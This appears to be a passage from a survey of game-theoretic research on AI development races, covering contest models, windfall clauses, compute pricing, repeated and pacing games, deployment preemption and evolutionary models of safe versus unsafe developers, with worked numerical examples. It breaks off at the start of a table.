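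In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is certain between evenly matched teams because the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead assume that the chance of winning rises with the gap in scores, at a rate set by the race's decisiveness, *m*. When *m* is 0, the winner is random. At an *m* of 6, a state with a score 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time, and at an *m* of 50 it wins more than 99% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues' and gives the same safety levels.

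Two states that know they are evenly matched no longer drop all precautions. Given the model's payoffs, each chooses a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1. If *e* is 0.9, the risk of disaster is 26% when *m* is 3, 63% when *m* is 6 and 89% when *m* is 20. When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so the states keep most of their precautions.

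Whether public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer therefore depends on how decisive the race is. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or find that they are close and cut corners on safety. In a very decisive race, the added danger when rivals are close outweighs the added safety when they are far apart. In a less decisive race, even close rivals gain little from cutting corners, so public knowledge makes the race safer overall. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with *e* = 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, the switch occurs at *m* = 6. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

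Whether AI labs should reveal more about their capabilities therefore depends partly on how decisive the race is (*m*), which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when developers still have to search for an idea that works. Openness about who is ahead could therefore be dangerous if AGI comes from enlarging today's systems, but it should help if AGI needs a discovery that any of several labs might make.

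They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. Funding grew sharply, secrecy tightened, and the United States went ahead with the Trinity test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, so enmity would have risen along with decisiveness. Calculations had also shown that igniting the atmosphere was improbable, so it's not clear how much safety the project gave up.

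The paper's example of private information is the missile race. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The case shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can drive a race. It's weaker evidence about safety, since a count of missiles doesn't measure how carefully either country built them.

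The loser may also be able to cause a disaster, for instance through a failed test before the race ends. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes both sides less careful, because part of the benefit of a state's precautions then comes when it loses, and it values a safe world less if its rival has won. In the version where neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, with an *e* of 0.9, each state's safety is 45% lower when winner and loser contribute equally to the danger than when only the winner contributes (unless the states were already completely safe).

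A long lead isn't always reassuring either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In that model, a moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A bigger lead may therefore fail to make a race between bitter enemies safer, even though that is where people most want to rely on it.

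### Racing for a prize with negative value

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers do not choose how capable they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Resources put into speed raise a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while those put into safety lower the chance that AGI brings catastrophe but delay its arrival.

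When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share of them on speed. A firm without rivals gains from speed only by getting AGI sooner, while a firm with rivals also gains by beating them to the prize and bears only part of the harm from skimping on safety. Splitting the industry into more firms therefore brings AGI sooner and makes it more likely to be catastrophic.

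Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet firms still race. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do so "because other firms are racing."

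Suppose, for example, that five firms are racing to build AGI, and that AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100 points. If it turns out safe, the winner gets 100 and the others get nothing. Reaching AGI is then worth 40 − 60, or −20, to the winner, so a firm with no rivals would stop. But if one of the five firms drops out, the others keep racing, and it still has an expected loss of 60. Staying in gives it a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 40 on average, which reduces its expected loss to 52, so it keeps racing.

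The firm would do better to leave if its departure cut the chance of catastrophe below 52%. It might have that much influence with one rival but probably not with nineteen, so the number of firms matters. The logic is similar to that of the two-player games, where *x* cancelled out once a rival had started. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model of when to invest and also finds that firms race for a losing prize.

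This could explain why executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology, and they may be sincere in doing both. Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may also support regulation out of self-interest, because rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals. Firms might have less innocent reasons too, such as keeping out newcomers, and the model can't be used to tell these motives apart.

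The effect of the number of firms is less settled than these results suggest. A year earlier, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. In its model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. Adding a second competitor creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be equilibria. Both models imply that one developer is better than two, but they differ on whether ten are worse than three. The reason is probably that firms in the other model split a budget between speed and safety, while players in Polborn's choose how far to push a dangerous activity.

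### Resources, commitments and public projects

The effect of extra resources on safety also depends on the critical market size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. If the number of firms is below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer, because firms that expect to gain from AGI spend part of the extra resources on safety, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and giving more support to those that remain, but this would also concentrate control over AGI, which is itself a danger.

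Commitments can help too. If a firm convincingly binds itself to develop slowly and safely, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its rivals to slow down as well, and everyone can end up better off. Armstrong and colleagues' equations give a similar result in some cases. With a lead of 0.1 and an *e* of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2, the risk is 80%, and the leader's expected payoff is 0.2. If the leader irrevocably commits to complete safety before the runner-up chooses, the runner-up wins with a safety level just under 0.9, and the risk falls to about 10%. The leader values a rival's safe win at half its own, so its expected payoff rises to 0.45. With an *e* of 1, it would get nothing from losing and would never make the commitment.

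That calculation lets one team move first, unlike Armstrong and colleagues' original model. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that the original model is static, so it leaves out what each team can observe about the other during the race. This omission matters because a commitment is worth little if rivals can't see whether a firm is keeping it.

A government could also enter the race with a project that puts safety first. According to the University of Chicago, such a project could improve the outcome by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to be more cautious. These benefits depend on the project staying cautious once it has a chance of winning. A government that mainly wanted to beat another country might run the project as any other contestant would.

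Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, look at the price of computing power, or compute. In their model, firms buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. The odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

(compute spent on safety)^*α* × (performance)^−*θ*.

Performance rises with the compute spent on it, raised to the power *β*. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how strongly safety and performance, respectively, respond to more compute. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

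If firms are identical, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely only when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and cheaper chips lead firms to double both kinds of spending. If *θ* is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by 29%, which would lower a probability of 80% to 74%. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds rise by 19%, which would raise the same probability to 83%. Expensive chips therefore improve safety only if the difficulty of making AI safe grows faster than the resources available to do it. Jensen and colleagues test different values of *θ* rather than measuring it, and they note that there is much less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

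A small subsidy to one firm can make the race more dangerous, while a very large one puts the firm so far ahead that it can be almost perfectly safe. This is another form of the lead-over-enmity result, and it assumes a fixed prize, so a firm with an unbeatable lead gains nothing from making its system more capable. When greater performance makes safety much harder, a subsidy usually does more good if it goes to the more productive firm, because helping the weaker one catch up leads both to cut back on safety.

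In the model, a firm is worried about safety if it thinks safety is expensive to achieve. Subsidizing the most worried firm usually makes a disaster less likely if that firm is much more worried than its rivals, but often makes one more likely if it is only somewhat more worried. A government choosing between labs that all say they are concerned would have trouble telling which case it was in.

### Sharing the winner's profits

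Enmity is the only term in Armstrong and colleagues' formula that a contract might change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others in which firms promise in advance to donate a large share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Losing the race then matters less to a firm because the winner gives away much of the profit.

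The effect depends on the share pledged, *τ*, and on how much the firms value the causes. Bova and colleagues represent this valuation with a donation enmity, *d*, which is 0 if a firm values a donation as much as keeping the money and 1 if it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies the enmity between firms by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*) and the value of the whole prize by 1 − *τd*.

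Take again a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.5, which gave a risk of 60%, and set *d* to 0.4.

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 36% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 0.20 | 0% | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The leader gives away most of its profits and is still better off, because the prize is much more likely to survive. The clause is most attractive when the race is most dangerous. A leader already far enough ahead to be completely safe would only lose by signing.

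Each firm might hope to stay out while the others sign, so Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only if every competitor joins. This turns the decision into something like a stag hunt. They also argue that promises made early are credible, because firms usually still prefer the clause to no clause after they learn who is ahead. That argument applies only until a firm wins. The winner would then rather keep the money, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it might be powerful enough by then to obstruct the courts.

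The clause also works only if the winner can divide the prize. Profits are easy to share, but a state that races for military supremacy can't give part of it away and still have what it wanted. The clause therefore seems better suited to a race between companies than to one between the United States and China.

### Does safety always cost speed?

These arguments all assume a trade-off between safety and speed. Roussel and colleagues write that safety "acts as a tax on capability", because checks and staged releases slow a developer down. Rendall and colleagues say that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. If neglecting safety gave developers no such advantage, they would have no competitive reason to do it, and there would be no race to the bottom.

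The assumed trade-off between speed and safety looks wrong for many ordinary failures. Few people would buy a self-driving car that was fast but kept crashing, which is Jensen and colleagues' example of a *θ* near or below zero. An assistant that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and that fierce competition should make firms invest heavily in preventing many types of accident.

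Customers can reward safety only if they can see it and suffer without it themselves. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects businesses and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often can't judge the risks and don't bear all of them. When a firm uses a system only internally, no outside buyer can reward safety. This matters for the race to AGI because a lab may use its most capable system to build the next one before selling the first to anyone.

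Markets protect people least from catastrophe. Buyers can't use past experience to avoid a product that would end the world, and most of the victims would not be customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that AI firms neglect research on catastrophic risks even while investing in other kinds of safety, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. The trade-off between speed and safety is therefore most plausible for the disasters that the contest models are about.

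The size of the tax matters as much as whether it exists. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, raising *μ* from 2 to 10 cuts the tax for complete safety to a fifth of its former size, relative to the differences between teams. With two teams, public capabilities and an *e* of 1, this reduces the risk from 42% to 10%, because a precaution that slows a team slightly is worth skipping only when the race is extremely close.

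*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar point about real policy. It argues that safety rules wouldn't make the United States lose its lead over China, and that the country should concentrate on keeping its advantage in computing power and protecting its secrets from espionage. If American models are a year or two ahead, a month-long test uses up only a small part of that lead. But the American labs are much closer to one another, so a month's delay could make one of them lose its place unless the rules delayed all of them equally.

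## Models of racing and restraint over time

In the contest models, each developer decides once how careful to be. Real developers can watch one another and change course, so each can hold back as long as the others do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join it. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin*, one of several papers that model whether such a deal could hold without enforcement.

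### Threats in a repeated game

Suppose two developers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, racing alone gives a developer a payoff of *T* = 4, shared restraint gives each *R* = 3, and mutual racing gives each *P* = 2. Both use the grim trigger strategy, so they hold back until someone races and then race forever. A payoff one round away is worth *δ* times the same payoff now, where the discount factor *δ* is between 0 and 1.

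Keeping to the deal is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*). Breaking it brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the deal is at least as good when

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Suppose a developer receives 3 in each round that the deal holds, 4 in the round it breaks the deal, and 2 in every round after that. Keeping the deal is worth at least as much as breaking it only if the discount factor is at least 1/2. If the discount factor is 0.9, keeping the deal is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 22. If it is 0.4, keeping the deal is worth 5 and breaking it is worth about 5.3.

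The threat is credible because neither developer gains by stopping alone once both are racing. For the same reason, racing from the first round is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

In a repeated game, a round lasts as long as it takes to notice a breach and respond. A firm that values next year's profits at 90% of this year's would keep an agreement even if noticing and responding took six years. Agreements are therefore unlikely to break down because of impatience alone.

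The bigger problem, as in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, is that one developer may win outright before the punishment starts. If winning is worth 100 and the discount factor is 0.9, a developer gains by cheating once a one-round head start gives it more than about a 10% chance of winning for good. A known finishing date would be worse still. Both developers would race in the last round because no later punishment could deter them. They would then have no future restraint to protect in the round before, so they would race in that round too, and so on back to the first.

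### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a competition that nobody wins outright. Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, and determines the highest safe level of capability. If the more capable firm exceeds that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard rate stays the same or rises as the gap between the firm's capability and the safe level grows. Pausing removes the danger only once safety research has caught up.

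Each extra unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a proportional rate *α*, and each extra unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Suppose the firms start level and exactly at the safe limit. If they pace, meaning that both advance at speed *g*, there is no risk. If they race, they face the hazard *λ*. For each unit of starting profit, the two paths are worth

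pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

racing: 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*).

The racing formula assumes a constant hazard. If the hazard changes as capability pulls ahead, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value, and compare it with two cutoffs.

| Effective hazard | Which of the two is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | racing only |
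| between the cutoffs | racing and pacing |
| above (1 − *g*)*α* | pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms prefer the race even after allowing for disaster, so they face no dilemma, though the public might still prefer that they pace.

The upper cutoff concerns a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)*α*, but it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. Above this cutoff, slowing down is worthwhile even though the rival takes advantage of it, so permanent racing can't be an equilibrium.

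With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. Pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing 0.345, so both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh plot a similar case in which a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The leader gets 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races immediately.

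The situation resembles a stag hunt. The range in which firms can get stuck in the worse equilibrium is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it grows with the damage a rival's progress does. If firms barely took business from each other, they would almost always settle on whichever path gave both a higher payoff.

Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing can hold even if firms respond only to current positions, not past behaviour. A firm that falls behind races until it catches up, and firms pace when they are level at the safe limit. The grim trigger can also sustain permanent pacing. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the trigger does so exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. This condition includes no minimum discount factor because each firm immediately sees the other speed up, so a cheat gets no head start.

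Pacing is harder to start once both firms are above the safe limit, because they remain at risk until safety research catches up. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, waiting is better than continuing to race only if the firms are less than about 0.06 above the limit, and two racing firms exceed it by that much in about 0.12 time units.

Faster safety research favours pacing, because firms give up less growth by pacing. With *g* at 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.9 rules out permanent racing. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development, because the gap opens very slowly. Patience matters only when the hazard rises with the gap, because patient firms give more weight to dangers later in a race.

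These results assume that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, and that everyone knows where the safe limit is, though nobody can measure such a limit today. Firms could also agree on something riskier than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard and the discount rate are low enough, there is an equilibrium in which reciprocal bursts of risky development leave both firms better off than pacing does.

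### Hidden models

Fudenberg and Koh also add a lag, *L*, between building a model and deploying it, so firms' new models are hidden at first. Models become visible, earn profits and create risk only once they are deployed. A firm that secretly starts racing therefore has *L* units of time before its rival can respond. By then it has built a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps if both firms race from that point on.

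With a constant hazard *λ* and the other numbers unchanged, the formula for the value of cheating simplifies to

1/(1.5 + *λ*) − e^(−(1.5 + *λ*)*L*) × [1/(1.5 + *λ*) − 1/(2 + *λ*)].

At a hazard of 0.9, the value of cheating is 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4*L*), where *L* is the lag. With no lag, this is 0.345, the same as open racing. It rises towards 0.417 as the lag grows, and passes the 0.400 available from pacing at a lag of about 0.61. With a longer lag, the firms cannot sustain a pacing agreement even though both would still prefer pacing to an open race, so secrecy turns the stag hunt back into something like a prisoner's dilemma.

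| Hazard | Value of open racing | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | any lag |

The more dangerous racing is, the longer cheating can go undetected without undermining an agreement, because the cheater is also exposed to the hazard. These detection lags can't be converted into months. At a discount rate of 3, profits one time unit away are worth only 5% as much as profits today, so a time unit is much longer than a year for any ordinary firm.

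Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest an outside evaluator who works inside the company, such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This would shorten or remove the lag before rivals learn of a firm's progress. It wouldn't guarantee restraint, since racing is an equilibrium at every lag when development is hidden.

The assumption that hidden models have no effect until deployment is doubtful. A lab can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which would make cheating more profitable than the formula implies. The model could also cause an accident before any rival knew it existed.

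### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, the same economists model two firms that can stop developing technology but can never restart. Disaster occurs if the leading technology crosses an unknown threshold, so the danger comes from developing new technology, not using existing technology. Once both firms stop, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have.

When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race has a limit. Suppose two firms split a fixed market in proportion to e^*t*, where *t* is a firm's level of technology, and the hazard of disaster is 0.1 times the leader's level. A firm one level ahead then has 73% of the market. A firm whose rival never left level 0 would stop at about level 1.6, with a 12% chance of having caused a disaster by then. Two active firms always get at least that far and may continue as far as level 5, by which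 point the chance of disaster is 71%.

The two firms won't pass level 5, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone. But they would have done better never to start, since two firms that stop together share the market equally at any level. Perfect information limits the damage in this example but doesn't eliminate it.

If a firm takes long enough to learn that its rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If firms learn of a stop quickly enough, both always stop eventually, though each would prefer the other to stop first.

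Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a type that never stops. They examine a case in which the firms would stop immediately if they trusted each other. With little trust, the firms race until disaster. With moderate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. With high trust, endless racing between two rational firms becomes very unlikely.

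More transparency can do harm when trust is moderate. With faster detection, a firm loses less by continuing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. If both firms do this, neither stops first, and the equilibrium with early stopping disappears. That equilibrium returns when detection becomes faster still. The case for openness is simpler in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where a firm that slowed down by mistake could speed up again.

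### Deploying before a rival

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) looks at the final step, when one of two players deploys AGI. It starts from the theory of real options, which treats the right to invest later as valuable in itself. When an investment is uncertain and can't be undone, it is often better to wait and learn more. Competition reduces the value of waiting because a rival may take the prize first. Economists use the term "preemption" for a move made to forestall a rival.

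The first player to deploy, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share *S*. Otherwise a catastrophe occurs and each player loses *D*.

leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out, as *x* did in the two-player games once a rival had started racing. Leading is better once *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is. But the leader expects to gain from deployment only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect a loss. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms also race at an expected loss, but their choices affect the risk.

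Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100, the winner takes everything, *π* is 80%, *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. The leader's expected payoff is −130 and the follower's is −200. The suicide region covers prize values from 12.5 to 262.5. Doubling *D* raises the upper end to 512.5 but doesn't change the lower end. A higher probability of catastrophe raises the lower end, because an unsafe system brings no prize. If *π* fell to 40%, the lower end would rise to 25.

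Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that a player who waits always faces a rival that deploys at once, with the same chance of catastrophe. If neither player deployed, both would get zero, which is much better than −130, so the game is again a stag hunt. With these numbers, a player should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 65% likely to do so.

Tan says that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the 2026 revision of his paper, is about a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. He describes the assumption fairly, but it settles most of the question in advance. He also leaves it to future research to value the option to wait. The thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment, so the model can't measure how much a player would gain by waiting while *π* improved.

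The same issue affects his comparison with nuclear deterrence. Tan argues that fear of destruction restrains nuclear powers because a country that doesn't strike survives, whereas a player that doesn't deploy AGI may still die in someone else's accident. But he assumes that the nuclear rival also holds back and that the AGI rival doesn't. If the AGI rival held back too, the threshold for deployment when the winner takes everything would be (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, which is the same as his formula for a nuclear first strike.

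Better safety research could in principle eliminate the suicide region. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) uses Tan's thresholds to show that the region disappears when (1 − *π*)*D* is no more than *IS*/(1 − 2*S*). If the follower gets 20% of the prize, with *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, *π* has to reach about 99.7%. If the winner takes everything, the region remains as long as there is any chance of catastrophe.

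To calm the race between AI labs, Kapelko proposes a voluntary body that would pair labs to share computing power and data, charge them a fee, and spend the money on safety research. Labs might bypass the body after their first deal, but the threat of exclusion from later deals would deter them if they valued those deals enough. The plan would speed up the race unless the research improved safety without making AI more capable.

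### Do warning accidents deter?

Tan argues that a serious but survivable AI accident would not slow the race, though many people expect one to frighten governments and firms into cooperating. His examples include a trading system that sets off a financial collapse and a program that cuts power to hospitals to balance the grid. Such an accident might persuade both players that *D* is larger than they had thought, but *D* cancels out. He makes an exception for an accident severe enough to bring in new rules that change the payoffs.

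An accident could even speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Deploying first then seems to protect everyone from the rival's less safe system. Tan calls this perceived benefit the saviour premium, which equals *D* times the difference between the probabilities the player assigns to each system being safe. If those are 80% for its own system and 70% for its rival's, the premium is 100 when *D* is 1,000 and 200 when *D* is 2,000.

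Both arguments are weaker if it is possible that neither player will deploy. The table uses the numbers from the previous example to show how sure a player must be that its rival is about to deploy before it is worth deploying first.

| | *D* = 1,000 | *D* = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Player thinks both systems are 80% safe | 65% | 83% |
| Player thinks its own is 80% safe and its rival's is 70% safe | 43% | 55% |

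A player that trusts its own system more is more willing to deploy it. But in both rows, a larger *D* makes the player less willing, because deploying means accepting a risk that it might have avoided altogether. Tan's claim holds when the rival is certain to deploy. The less certain the rival's deployment is, the more a frightening accident should deter the player from deploying.

An accident could also matter in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where the level of danger affects whether firms race. If an accident raised both firms' estimate of the hazard from 0.4 to 0.9, pacing would become an equilibrium, whereas before racing had been the only one. The firms would still have to switch to pacing together. These models don't show whether real incidents have slowed firms down.

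### Waiting to learn

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe directly model the benefit of waiting. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, moving through three possible levels of knowledge. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. The technology is completely safe at the top level of knowledge.

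Winning is worth 0 to a state, losing is worth −*e*, and a disaster is worth −1 to both states, where *e* is the enmity between them. Since *e* is below 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster, but a state may still risk one if waiting means defeat.

Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits, while a hurried deployment would give it a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of disaster and a 50% chance of losing anyway. The gamble is worth −0.2 − 0.5*e*, which is better than −*e* only when enmity, *e*, is above 0.4. A laggard more hostile than that would gamble, but if it caught up, it could win without gambling, so a longer lead doesn't always make a race between enemies safer.

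In this model, safer technology can make an eventual disaster more likely. In one example with *e* at 0.3, the states always deploy their most powerful version when the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits, and above 20%, there is one in which both wait. A discovery that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could increase the overall chance of disaster because both states would stop waiting.

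This happens only over part of the range, and larger improvements do reduce the danger. Safety discoveries are also more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals take the most dangerous option after a smaller improvement in safety. The example uses the equilibrium with the least risk, so states that coordinated badly could face greater risk.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster safety research never undermines pacing, probably because firms can keep exactly to a level that carries no risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states have no such level until they master the technology, and a partial improvement in safety can be just enough to tempt them to take the risk.

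A leader can also make waiting more attractive to a laggard. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can sometimes be self-enforcing. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

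### Who bears the disaster

In all four models, a disaster hurts both competitors equally, whichever of them causes it, but the prospect of one restrains them in only some of the models. The difference comes mostly from what one side can achieve by holding back.

| Model | What a disaster costs | Effect of one side holding back |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | both firms lose all later profits | a leader that keeps to the safe limit removes the risk until its rival catches up |
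| *Racing to Ruin* | both firms lose all later profits | the risk ends only if the other firm sees this and stops too |
| *The Suicide Region* | both players lose *D* | none, because the rival deploys anyway |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | both states lose more than they would by losing the race | the state may learn to deploy safely, but may lose the race first |

Firms in these models take little account of harm to everyone else. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a disaster matters to the firms only because it ends their profits. Suppose disasters happen at a rate of 0.9, but only one in three ruins the firms and the rest harm other people. The firms then act as if the hazard were 0.3, which is below the lower cutoff of 0.5, so only racing is an equilibrium. If every disaster ruined the firms, pacing could be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to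 sustain if firms took account of losses to society.

Even Tan's measure of the social cost, 2*D*, covers only the two players' combined loss, not the rest of the world's. He proposes an extra penalty that falls only on the player that deploys, so it doesn't cancel out. If the winner takes everything, a penalty of 2*D* would delay deployment until the players' joint expected gain was positive. In the earlier example, the penalty would be 2,000 for a prize worth 100. Tan accepts that nobody could post enough collateral to cover a global catastrophe, and considers the proposal more practical for survivable accidents.

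The proposal also mixes two kinds of penalty. Tan describes money that a developer posts in advance and forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. But his equation charges the penalty only when the system fails, which happens 20% of the time in the example. If the developer always paid for deploying without a certificate, a penalty of 400 would deter it as well as the 2,000 in the example. That is still four times the value of the prize, and two rival states would need someone able to collect it.

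## Evolutionary models of safe and unsafe developers

The players in the models so far reason about their rivals. In evolutionary game theory, which biologists first used to study contests between animals, players instead follow fixed strategies, compare results and tend to copy whoever has done well, so successful strategies spread even if nobody understands why they work. Researchers apply this approach to AI to study whether careful developers would survive if developers copied their most successful competitors.

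### Speed, safety and a final prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers to complete *W* steps. The first to finish wins a prize, *B*, which they split if they tie. In each round, they also share a market benefit, *b*, in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost, *c*, and completes one step per round. An unsafe developer doesn't pay this cost and completes *s* steps per round, where *s* is greater than 1.

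This table shows a developer's payoff in a single round, excluding the final prize and any disaster. It uses the paper's usual values of *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5.

| Developer's conduct | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | *b*/2 − *c* = 1.0 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2.0 |

Unsafe conduct is dominant here, but two unsafe developers also earn more than two safe ones, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Private and common interests conflict only once the model includes the risk of disaster. A developer that is always unsafe has probability *p* of losing everything it has earned, and one that is unsafe half the time has probability *p*/2.

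The population usually contains 100 developers, which race in pairs. Sometimes one developer compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*βd*)), where *d* is the other's average payoff minus its own and *β* is how strongly payoffs influence copying. If *β* is 0.1, a developer has a 73% chance of copying one that averages 10 points more and a 27% chance of copying one that averages 10 points less. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

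### When safety spreads

Suppose the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 steps. The model counts payoffs per round. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds, so each earns 50 a round from the prize and 1 from the market. An unsafe developer with a safe rival finishes in about 67 rounds, and its prize is worth 150 a round if no disaster happens. The safe rival earns only 0.6 a round, all from the market.

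| Risk of disaster, *p* | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Conduct that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
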